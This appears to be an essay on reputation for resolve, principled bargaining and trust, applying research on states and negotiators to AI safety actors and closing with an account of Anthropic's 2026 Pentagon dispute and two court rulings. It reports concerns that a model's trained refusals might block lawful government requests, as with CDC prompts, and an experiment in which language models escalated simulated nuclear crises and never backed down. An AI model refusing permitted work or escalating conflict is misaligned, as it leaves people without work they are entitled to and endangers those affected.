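When an organisation changes its leader, opponents must decide whether the old reputation still applies. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found no sign that a new leader frees a state from its reputation. States that had backed down were challenged about as often after the leader responsible left office as before.

Other research gives leaders a larger role. In 2018, Jonathan Renshon, Allan Dafoe and Paul Huth concluded from survey experiments that reputations attach more strongly to leaders who have unusual influence over the policy in question, although some of the reputation outlasts an administration. Danielle Lupton's *Reputation for Resolve* (2020) argues that leaders acquire their own reputations, and that what they say and do early in office matters most. A regulator that applies a statute can therefore probably keep its reputation when its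 director retires, but a campaign group built around one outspoken founder may lose much of its own when the founder leaves. The successor's first dispute may then attract more attention than it deserves.

Past behaviour is only one of the things observers consider. For *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo showed ordinary Americans pairs of countries in a dispute, varied many features of each country at random, and asked which was more likely to stand firm. Respondents relied heavily on military capabilities, the stakes, signals such as mobilising troops, and past actions. They expected democracies to be less resolved than autocracies, the opposite of what one would expect if audience costs (the political penalty leaders face at home for backing down) made democracies' threats more believable. Randomising the features separates the effect of past behaviour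 from that of power, which is seldom possible with historical records. But respondents were told about past behaviour that a busy official would have to remember.

Observers may also judge an actor's resolve by conduct that doesn't involve them. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* describes how President Reagan's firing of striking air traffic controllers in 1981 impressed Soviet officials. A developer could similarly judge a safety actor by how it treated its own staff or a rival campaign. That would be a problem for an organisation that is firm in public but gives in to every donor.

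### Goliath's curse

Powerful states often fail to get what they demand by threatening force. If a reputation for resolve made others give way, those that carry out their threats should succeed. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) collects 210 cases in which one state demanded a material change from another and threatened force. Targets complied in full 41 percent of the time. They complied in 36 percent of cases when the challenger outspent them militarily, and in almost 60 percent when it did not. Nuclear-armed states that threatened non-nuclear states succeeded only 18 percent of the time.

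Sechser (2010) argues in *Goliath's Curse* that a target may resist a strong challenger, even when it will probably lose, in the hope of discouraging later demands. Yielding would show that pressure works on the target, and a strong challenger is well placed to apply more. The challenger could still win by asking for less or offering something in return, but Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate how much compensation the target needs.

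Suppose a developer would lose 4 units by accepting outside audits and 6 by facing a hostile campaign. It gives in if it thinks the matter will end there. But if giving in might lead to a second demand, with a further loss of 5, the developer does better to resist when it thinks the chance of that demand is above 40 percent. At 60 percent, it would lose 7 on average by giving in. To change its mind, the campaign group would have to propose an audit that reduced the initial loss from 4 to less than 3.

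Sechser's historical case is Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted islands, a naval base and a new border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. According to Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Soviet negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking whether Finland might give up this or that island, and the Finns refused. The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died in the war.

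The case also fits a simpler explanation that Sechser gives in the same work: power tempts challengers to ask for too much. Stalin passed up several Finnish counter-offers. The raw success rates can't distinguish between these explanations, and they may also reflect weak states threatening stronger ones only when they have good reason to expect success. *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining* (Sechser 2018) tests more directly whether targets worry about the next demand, using more than 200 threats. Challengers that were less able to make further demands succeeded more often, as one would expect if targets had this worry.

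Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, agree that targets look ahead but doubt that they resist to seem tough. They think a target resists because it expects more demands whatever it does. The challenger lacks a believable promise to stop, which Schelling thought every threat depends on.

In a 2018 experiment, 1,028 Americans read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had made further demands on Vietnam after the deal. The first group was about 13 percent less willing to resist, and found China's threat just as believable. Greater Chinese power made its promise to demand nothing more less believable, but strengthened its threat by more, so in this scenario power still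 helped China get its way. Goliath's curse is therefore a tendency that other forces can outweigh, at least among members of the public who will not have to live with the decision.

### When a safety actor looks like Goliath

Few safety actors are stronger than the developers they bargain with, but a developer may still expect each demand to be followed by another. The clearest case is a regulator with broad powers, which can add conditions whenever it likes. A campaign group has less power, but if it openly wants to end the development of advanced AI, a developer has reason to see a request for audits as a step towards that. The group's reputation for never giving up its goal makes its threats more believable, but it also makes a promise to ask for nothing beyond audits harder to believe. The political scientist Max Abrahms found a similar problem among terrorists, whose extreme methods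 convince governments that their aims are extreme too.

A record of carrying out threats may make this worse. Sechser found that following through seems to bring few reputational benefits and considerable disadvantages, according to the University of Virginia's news site. Earlier studies by Paul Huth and colleagues, which Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo review, often found that bullying in one crisis, like conciliation, hurt a state in later ones.

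Developers also face many safety actors at once, which puts them in the chain store's position. A developer that gives in to one group may expect a dozen others to try the same method, even if the first group keeps its promise to stop. Governments seem to have this problem with separatists. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note in War on the Rocks that governments that make concessions to rebels are more likely to face further challenges than those that hold firm. A coalition that negotiates for several groups could reassure a developer more than any member could alone, provided it can get its members to keep to the agreement.

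A regulator can reassure developers by accepting limits on itself, such as a law that fixes its testing requirements for three years. An evaluator can reassure them by keeping to the agreed tests and saying publicly when a company has passed them. But if AI changes faster than the agreement, the safety actor may need to ask for more, which would damage its record of restraint. It could reduce the damage by stating in advance which new capabilities would reopen the talks.

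Some demands are too large for reassurance to matter. *Coercion, Survival, and War* points out that coercion often fails because policymakers demand more than their threats can secure. A company whose only product is advanced AI has little to gain from a promise that no further demands will follow if it stops building that product.

A safety-minded developer can also be in Finland's position. If a government asks it to drop one limit on how customers use its system, it may refuse, even if it could accept that change, because it expects the government to then ask it to drop another.

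An experiment with language models also showed the danger of strong threats without assurances. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Conflict accelerated when both sides had high credibility. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply, and no model ever chose to accommodate or withdraw.

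These results are weak evidence about people. Payne says such simulations need checking against known patterns of human reasoning. An earlier study he cites found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. The software also gave the models a memory in which recent moves counted most and major betrayals never faded, so the games cannot show whether human opponents would remember the same things.

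### From states to organisations

The evidence from states applies best where the same parties meet repeatedly over the same issue. Much of AI safety works this way, since only a few companies build the most advanced systems and an evaluator may deal with one of them several times a year. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results suggest that if the evaluator backs down, the company it is negotiating with will learn more from that than the company's competitors will.

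But these findings concern how often other states started disputes, which states usually want to avoid. For a safety actor, a year without disputes may mean that developers respect its red lines, or that they have stopped inviting it to meetings. A country can't replace a stubborn neighbour, but a developer can often choose another evaluator, so the same reputation that protects a state from attack could marginalise an evaluator. The findings apply more directly to whether developers will test the rules of a regulator, which they cannot replace.

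Other safety actors may benefit more from a reputation for keeping agreements. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite research showing that countries that uphold their alliance commitments are more sought after as partners and get better terms. An evaluator that protects confidential information, publishes when it said it would and asks for nothing outside the contract could likewise become more welcome, even if it never softens a finding.

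Organisations also leave a poorer record than states do. Foreign ministries keep files for decades, and a military retreat is hard to hide. A safety actor's concession may be one sentence in a confidential contract, and the developer's negotiator may have changed jobs before the contract comes up for renewal. Staff often move between developers, campaign groups and government, so a negotiator may arrive with a personal reputation that has little to do with the new employer's.

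## Does a stand on moral principle work differently from ordinary toughness?

Most of the bargainers described so far held out for a larger share. Safety actors usually say they hold out because giving way would be wrong. Psychologists have mostly studied these two kinds of firmness in separate experiments, and people seem to react to them differently.

### Acting tough and being known for it

Negotiators who bargain hard usually get more money, while soft bargainers do better on social and emotional measures, according to *Being tough or being nice?* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014), which combined 34 studies of negotiations over a fixed amount. Hard bargaining brought the largest economic gains when the negotiators could see each other and when they knew the range of deals open to them. Hüffmeier and colleagues had expected soft bargainers to get more when a breakdown was likely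 and expensive, but they didn't.

Other studies have found similar results. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* pooled 90 studies with 16,334 participants and found that whoever made the first offer did better by 0.42 standard deviations, a moderate advantage. The size of the first offer also correlated with the value of the final agreement, at 0.62. HKUST's business school (2022) describes an experiment in which researchers posed as iPhone buyers on Craigslist and got larger discounts when they wrote in a tough, firm style. When pairs haggled over an antique sugar bowl in a laboratory, friendly buyers paid about 15 percent more.

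These studies are less reliable on how often toughness ends in no deal, which is what a safety actor worried about marginalisation would most want to know. *A Deep Dive Into Distributive Concession Making and the Likelihood of Impasses* (Mertes, Kunz and Hüffmeier, 2023) points out that some earlier experiments left so little room for agreement that talks were bound to fail often, while others paid people for agreeing.

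In an experiment by Tinsley and colleagues, experienced negotiators lost their advantage once novices had heard they were tough. This seems to contradict the findings above, but the iPhone sellers knew nothing about the buyer until the message arrived, whereas the novices were warned in advance and had time to become suspicious and bargain hard themselves. Toughness can therefore help in a single encounter and still hurt a negotiator who is known for it. According to a review by INSEAD Knowledge, such a reputation is also hard to lose, because people look for behaviour that fits it and ignore behaviour that doesn't.

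Safety actors deal with the same few developers repeatedly, so they are more like Tinsley's negotiators than strangers on Craigslist. They also bargain over more than price. For example, an evaluator might offer a faster report in return for earlier access, but a developer that expects a trick is less likely to explore such a trade.

### Who people trust with their money

A reputation for following moral rules can make a person seem more trustworthy. Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, asked Americans to judge strangers by their answers to a moral puzzle. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. One stranger, the "outcome-maximiser", would push him because it is better to save five lives than one. The other, the "rule-follower", would not, because killing is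 wrong even if it has good consequences. Philosophers call these judgments consequentialist and deontological, respectively.

In the most realistic version, 144 people each played a *trust game* for real money with one of these strangers. One player decides how much of a small sum to send to a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. Players sent the rule-follower 59 percent of their money on average and the outcome-maximiser 40 percent, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations. When asked which partner they preferred, 74 percent chose the rule-follower. The gap was wider when people only gave an opinion. A group of 195 people rated both strangers and scored the rule-follower more than one standard deviation higher for trustworthiness.

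Part of this might be a dislike of anyone willing to shove a man off a bridge, so Everett and colleagues changed the story to have a switch drop him through a trapdoor. The 101 participants still favoured the rule-follower, but by a smaller margin. They sent 67 percent to the rule-follower and 56 percent to the person willing to sacrifice the man.

Crockett and Kahneman (2016), in *Deontology Or Trustworthiness?*, discuss a likely explanation, which is that someone who judges every act by its results might one day decide that the results justify breaking a rule when dealing with you. A developer choosing an evaluator has the same worry. If one evaluator promises never to reveal confidential information and another promises to reveal it only when the public benefit is large enough, the second policy may be more ethical, but the developer will find it easier to give the first evaluator access.

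### Whether rule-followers deserve the trust

Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, tested whether rule-followers behave better than outcome-maximisers. As in the earlier work, players trusted rule-followers more, sending them 69 percent of the money and outcome-maximisers 58 percent. But the two kinds of partner returned almost the same share, 33 and 34 percent. In a second experiment, people expected rule-followers to give a stranger 30 percent of a small sum and outcome-maximisers to give 24 percent. Rule-followers actually gave 22 percent and outcome-maximisers 24 percent, a difference that could be chance. Only 72 people played the partner in the first experiment, so it could have missed a modest difference, but the second had twice as many and also found no clear difference.

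Jillian Jordan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (2016). In one of their two experiments, people could find out exactly what helping would cost them before deciding whether to help. In the other, the researchers measured how long people spent thinking about that cost. More people helped without calculating when others could see how they made the decision. Observers trusted these uncalculating helpers more than people who helped after working out the cost, and the uncalculating helpers were in fact more trustworthy.

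The two sets of results may differ because observers saw different kinds of evidence. Capraro's rule-followers had only given an opinion about an imaginary trolley, and gave up nothing by doing so. Jordan's subjects had agreed to help without checking the cost, so they risked paying more than they wanted to. If this explains the difference, a mission statement about putting safety first is weak evidence of how an organisation will behave, and turning down a large contract is much stronger evidence. But observers may not distinguish carefully between the two, since Capraro's players trusted people based on their opinions alone.

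### Trust from people who already agree

A safety actor's principles may also earn it trust mainly from those who share them. In *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023), 930 people played trust games with eight partners each, after reading how each partner would handle an emergency at a military hospital. Gas is leaking into a room full of patients, and the only way to save them is to vent it into a room with one soldier inside. The researchers used 32 versions of the story, varying details such as how many patients were at risk and whether the gas was lethal.

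These details mattered much less than whether the player and the partner agreed. Out of ten credits, players who would vent the gas sent about 2.7 more to a partner who would do the same than to one who refused. Players who would refuse sent about 1.5 more to a fellow refuser. Since most people in this study favoured venting the gas, the outcome-maximisers received more trust overall.

Everett and colleagues had found a milder effect. In most of their trolley games, people who would push the man showed no clear preference between the partners, so the rule-follower gained trust from people who wouldn't push without losing it from those who would. Bostyn and colleagues used a larger sample and registered their analysis plan in advance, so their result deserves more weight, although nearly all of it comes from one story.

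Suppose an evaluator refuses on principle to approve any system that could help someone make a biological weapon. A minister who shares that fear will probably trust the evaluator more for refusing. An executive who thinks the danger is exaggerated may trust it less than an evaluator with no known views. If so, the evaluator gains trust mostly from its allies and the undecided public, while the company it is negotiating with remains suspicious.

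### Why a rigid rule can beat a sensible exception

*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why people value rules without exceptions so much, even though such rules are wasteful. If a rule allows exceptions for good reasons, and outsiders can't check those reasons, people without a good reason will claim an exception too.

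Suppose, in a simplified version of their model, that 100 evaluators have each promised to publish their findings by a fixed date. Twenty run into real technical trouble and publish late, and 12 of these are trustworthy. Of the other 80, 24 would delay a report to please a client if they thought they could get away with it. An outsider hears the same excuse from every evaluator who delays, and sometimes believes it when it is false.

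If false excuses succeed one time in ten, about 2.4 evaluators with false excuses join the 20 with real ones. The chance that a late evaluator with a believable excuse is trustworthy is then 12 in 22.4, or 54 percent. If false excuses succeed four times in ten, the chance falls to 12 in 29.6, or 41 percent. If trusting someone is worthwhile only when they are at least 50 percent likely to be trustworthy, outsiders should accept excuses in the first case and reject them all in the second. Rejecting them is unfair to the 12 trustworthy evaluators, but it gives the opportunists a reason to publish on time.

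Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible rules among friends and in close teams, and rigid ones among strangers or wherever excuses are easy to fake. On this reasoning, a safety actor gains most from a firm rule when it first deals with a developer, or when few outsiders understand the technical details. Once the two have worked together for several years, an exception may do little damage. No experiment supports the model, and it assumes that observers calculate these odds correctly.

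### Offers that make things worse

Holding a principle also changes how people respond to offers. A *sacred value* is one that people refuse to trade for money or other material gain. In 2007 the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues presented possible peace deals to Israelis and Palestinians who held such values about land and the rights of refugees. Adding money to a deal made them less willing to accept it, according to Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off*. But opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession over something it held sacred. Israeli settlers, for example, objected less to giving up land if Palestinians would renounce their right of return.

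In ordinary bargaining, a larger payment can only help. In this case, it implied that the principle was for sale, which people found insulting. A developer could easily make the same mistake by offering to fund a campaign group's research in response to its moral objection. It might do better to admit publicly that the group was right about an earlier release, which would be much cheaper but perhaps more embarrassing.

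Ginges and colleagues studied people living through a violent conflict, and few disputes about AI are as bitter. But ordinary political opinions can have a similar effect. The political scientist Timothy Ryan found that people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong "oppose compromises, punish compromising politicians, and forsake material gains", as quoted in Pacific Standard's *Why Political Compromise Is So Hard*. This was true of economic issues as well as others. Seeing an issue this way was a better predictor of unwillingness to compromise than thinking it important or being personally affected by it.

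In *Moral Obstinacy in Political Negotiations*, Delton, DeScioli and Ryan (2020) studied bargaining with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses it. They found that people with stronger moral convictions bargained more aggressively, and that liberals and conservatives differed substantially in which issues they felt strongly about.

A campaign leader who presents outside audits as a moral duty rather than good policy can expect her members to punish a compromise more harshly, which raises her audience costs. The other side may also have moral convictions. A defence official who considers it a duty to give soldiers the best available tools may see a developer's restrictions as wrong, not just inconvenient.

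### Principles that depend on the alternative

People sometimes trade what they call sacred. In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations* (Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues, 2009), 212 business students negotiated in pairs over a forest. One student represented a logging company that had bought the right to cut four groves, and the other represented a Native American tribe to whom the land was sacred. They could bargain over the number of groves, the method of logging, and how many educational facilities the company would pay for.

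Before negotiating, some pairs were told to write as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while the others wrote about how they would approach the negotiation. Every pair would go to court if they didn't reach a deal, but the experiment varied their expected odds. In some pairs both sides thought they had a 75 percent chance of winning, and in others both thought they had only a 25 percent chance.

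| | Strong alternatives: principles | Strong alternatives: control | Weak alternatives: principles | Weak alternatives: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that failed | 21% | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Combined value of the outcome (millions) | 5.20 | 5.57 | 5.48 | 5.10 |
| Opponent's credibility (out of 7) | 4.00 | 4.53 | 4.83 | 4.58 |
| Liking for the opponent (out of 7) | 3.77 | 4.29 | 4.72 | 4.50 |

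When both sides were confident about going to court, thinking about principles led to more failed talks, worse deals and a lower opinion of the opponent, but it made no clear difference to any of these when both were pessimistic. Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people stand on principle only when they have a good alternative to a deal, and otherwise trade. Students with strong environmental views behaved much like those with moderate views.

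The evidence on failed talks is limited. Only about 50 pairs had strong alternatives, so the failure rates of 21 percent and 4 percent represent roughly five failed talks versus one. The drop in liking and credibility is more convincing because it comes from about twice as many individual ratings.

"Pseudo-sacred" may also be an unfair name for what the tribe's negotiators did. When the tribe had a weak case, going to court was worth minus 2,600 points to it, mostly because it would probably lose all the trees. Letting the company log all four groves selectively, with nothing in return, was worth minus 1,920. Someone who cared only about the forest would have preferred even that deal to a trial. A safety actor that accepts a weak law because the alternative is no law may be in the same position, and its critics will still say that it abandoned its principles.

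If people give up their principles when their alternatives get worse, a developer or government facing a principled refusal has less reason to improve its offer and more reason to damage the other side's alternatives, for example by discouraging that side's funders or other customers. A moral stand could then provoke escalation where ordinary haggling would have led to a counter-offer. Tenbrunsel and colleagues did not test this, since their students couldn't change each other's chances in court. Both students in each pair also had equally strong alternatives and had written the same kind of essay, whereas most campaign groups face a company that has better alternatives and doesn't see the issue as sacred.

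### What observers reward and what they resent

Much of the trust that rule-followers receive seems to come from being easy to predict. *Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) describes six studies that Martin Turpin and colleagues ran with 1,988 Americans and 81 members of the Dani people of Papua. Participants again preferred people who refused to sacrifice one life for several, but the preference disappeared when the researchers made those who would make the sacrifice seem more predictable. Participants also closely linked being predictable with being consistent and reliable.

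A safety actor might therefore earn much of this trust without being uncompromising. An evaluator that announces which terms it will trade and which it won't, and keeps to that, is as predictable as one that trades nothing. An organisation that calls every demand non-negotiable but drops some each year has the disadvantages of rigidity without being any more predictable.

Observers also seem to reward people who visibly make a sacrifice. Jordan's experiments support this most directly. Everett and colleagues found a weaker version in an experiment with 292 people. Outcome-maximisers seemed more moral if they said the decision had been very difficult, but players didn't send them more money as a result. A safety actor that has to compromise may keep some goodwill by saying that it found the choice painful, but that probably won't persuade a developer to give it more access.

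People appear to like moral rules partly because many such rules protect someone. David Pizarro, one of Everett's co-authors, told Newswise that rule-followers appeal to us "not because they are sticklers for the letter of the law" but because their rules stress respect for other people's wishes. In one of the team's stories, which supports his view, a wounded soldier asks his comrades to kill him before the enemy captures and tortures him. Bostyn and colleagues report that people trusted those who would do it more than those who followed the rule against killing and left him behind. They suggest a simpler explanation, that most people agree with mercy killing in this case and trust others who do too.

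If Pizarro is right, it matters a great deal whose choices a principle restricts. A developer that refuses to build something restricts itself, but one that forbids certain uses of a product it has sold restricts the customer, who may resent this even if the public approves. A campaign group that wants to stop everyone from building advanced AI is trying to restrict still more people. No experiment described here compared these kinds of demand directly.

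The evidence about contempt is also indirect. Tenbrunsel and colleagues drew on research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people asked to consider buying and selling human body parts felt more anger, were harsher in judging anyone who would allow it, and were more willing to cut off contact. In the forest negotiation, pairs who had written about their principles liked each other less, at least when they had good alternatives. But both members of a pair had written such essays, so the students may have disliked hearing moral language from their partners, or writing their own essays may have made them less tolerant.

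People may also credit rule-followers with warmth when a technical dispute calls for competence. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that people see rule-followers as warm and outcome-maximisers as competent. Capraro and colleagues cite a finding that people prefer a rule-follower as a friend or spouse but an outcome-maximiser as a political leader. An evaluator known mainly for its principles may therefore still have to convince a developer that its tests are good.

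The largest difference between the trust games and a real negotiation is whether the principle harms the person judging it. An observer loses nothing when someone refuses to push a man off an imaginary bridge, and can look forward to an honest partner. When a safety actor refuses a developer's terms, the developer loses a launch date or a sale. Observers stood to lose from the other side's principle only in the forest negotiation, where those with good alternatives found a principled opponent less credible.

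## What did Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms win and cost?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security and stopped buying from it. Anthropic sued in two courts, and the lawsuits made months of private emails and memos public. The fullest account of the facts is the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August.

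### The restrictions Anthropic dropped and the two it kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. A Pentagon agency cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions, so they existed only in the contract.

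In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two. This was what Pruitt calls firm flexibility, and it left the two sides much closer than the Pentagon later implied.

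Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each red line. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible practices that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not resolve his objection. For example, an agency might lawfully hold location records for millions of people. Its staff could never read them all, but a model could use them to build a profile of each person.

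Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to early March 2026. They traded draft clauses and stayed polite. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it decided against Anthropic. These offers weakened Anthropic's bargaining position by slightly improving the Pentagon's outside option, but they also made it harder to claim later that the company was holding the military hostage.

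Meanwhile, leaders on both sides made public commitments that made compromise harder. On 9 January the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI services contract. Later that month Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and in February he gave the *New York Times* an interview on the same subject. Hegseth now had to break his own rule to exempt Anthropic, and if Amodei gave way, he would be backing down publicly. They were like Schelling's two bargainers, who each sent a final offer before receiving the other's.

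### From the ultimatum to the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

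These threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the other that the Pentagon can't do without it. They also suggest that the Pentagon's alternatives were worse than Hegseth made them sound, since a buyer with many equally good suppliers has little reason to compel one of them.

Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, forbade any company that does business with the military from doing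 any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final.

Private bargaining between the Pentagon and Anthropic continued after the public decision that Hegseth had called final. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had described Anthropic in a memo as an unacceptable threat to national security. No agreement followed. It is unclear which side had moved, so the email is not evidence that the ban forced a concession from Anthropic or that Anthropic's firmness won one from the Pentagon.

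### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth's main objection was that Anthropic was trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that decisions about war should stay with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold critical technology or set conditions on its use creates an operational risk even if it has no intention of sabotage. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, similarly said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that the military needs full access to any Anthropic model built into its sensitive systems.

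This argument has force even if Amodei was right about the technology. Voters can remove a president who misuses surveillance, but not the head of a software supplier. A general planning an operation also has good reason to avoid any tool whose maker may later object to the plan. The argument's weakness is that the Pentagon could protect itself by buying from someone else, which Anthropic had offered to make easier.

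Michael's memo of 2 March added the concern that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought its red lines had been crossed. He wrote that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In his account, the risk grew during the negotiations as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, used the talks for its own public relations, and questioned the use of its technology while an operation was under way.

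The last complaint concerned a remark that an Anthropic executive made to a contractor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that press reports linked the remark to the 3 January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and identified the contractor as Palantir. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood, and before the ban Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to that use of Claude. Still, a casual question that might have passed unnoticed from another supplier can sound like a warning from one known for its red lines.

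The complaint about an approval role dates from a meeting on 4 December. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. They presumably meant to show flexibility, but for a military planner this may have been worse than a rule with no exceptions, since the supplier would be deciding by telephone during an operation. A safety actor could avoid this problem by writing any exceptions into the contract, so that the customer can tell in advance whether one applies.

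Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. By the end of the case, the government had stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running system.

A different version of the fear was more persuasive in the other case, which Anthropic lost on appeal. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) stresses that Anthropic also restricts Claude through training, and that these restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. The military will want newer versions, and because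 Anthropic trains each one, a new model could refuse an order at a bad moment without anyone intervening. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing important operations to fail.

This worry is reasonable, but it applies to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests. Signing a clause about lawful uses would not make a model more obedient. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic differed from other developers because officials no longer trusted it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the May hearing two of the appeal judges suggested the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack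 of trust in the vendor could justify the decision.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the ban on Anthropic. It accepted the use of its models for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement still respected red lines against mass domestic surveillance and using its models to direct autonomous weapons. It relied on existing laws and Pentagon policies to protect these red lines, along with technical safeguards that it would run itself. Critics replied that a promise to follow existing law added nothing. Within days, OpenAI said it had agreed extra wording with the Pentagon that ruled out deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

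In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. His objection follows from his argument about surveillance. If the danger lies in uses that the law permits, a supplier that accepts every lawful use has accepted the dangerous ones, whatever else it announces.

A more favourable view is that OpenAI got most of what Anthropic wanted by letting Hegseth say he had the access he had publicly demanded, for every lawful purpose. The contract's added wording could then pass as a clarification. This resembles Schelling's advice to help the other side reinterpret its commitment so that a concession looks consistent with it. How much OpenAI won depends on who interprets the wording when a lawful programme collects Americans' data as a by-product. A ban on deliberate surveillance leaves the Pentagon a good deal of room in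 such cases.

Anthropic's refusal may also have helped its competitor OpenAI get some of its terms. The Pentagon had just dismissed a supplier whose models it rated highly, so it needed a replacement more than it had a week earlier, and news coverage of the dispute had drawn attention to surveillance. Some OpenAI employees nevertheless joined Google employees in filing a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeal court.

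The leaked memo may have hurt Anthropic too. A news site published it on 4 March, the day of Michael's hopeful email. Lin found no sign that officials knew of the memo when they designated the company on 3 March, so it can't explain the ban, but the leak could have made a late agreement harder to reach.

### Two rulings on the cause

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The law firm Jones Walker explains that challenges under the broader law, which covers procurement across the federal government, go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the narrower defence law in the California court, along with the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The two courts therefore judged overlapping events under different rules.

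| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply-chain risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| What the court reviewed | The president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the defence law | The exclusion of Claude under the procurement law |
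| What brought the punishment | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Acceptable, because Anthropic got a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

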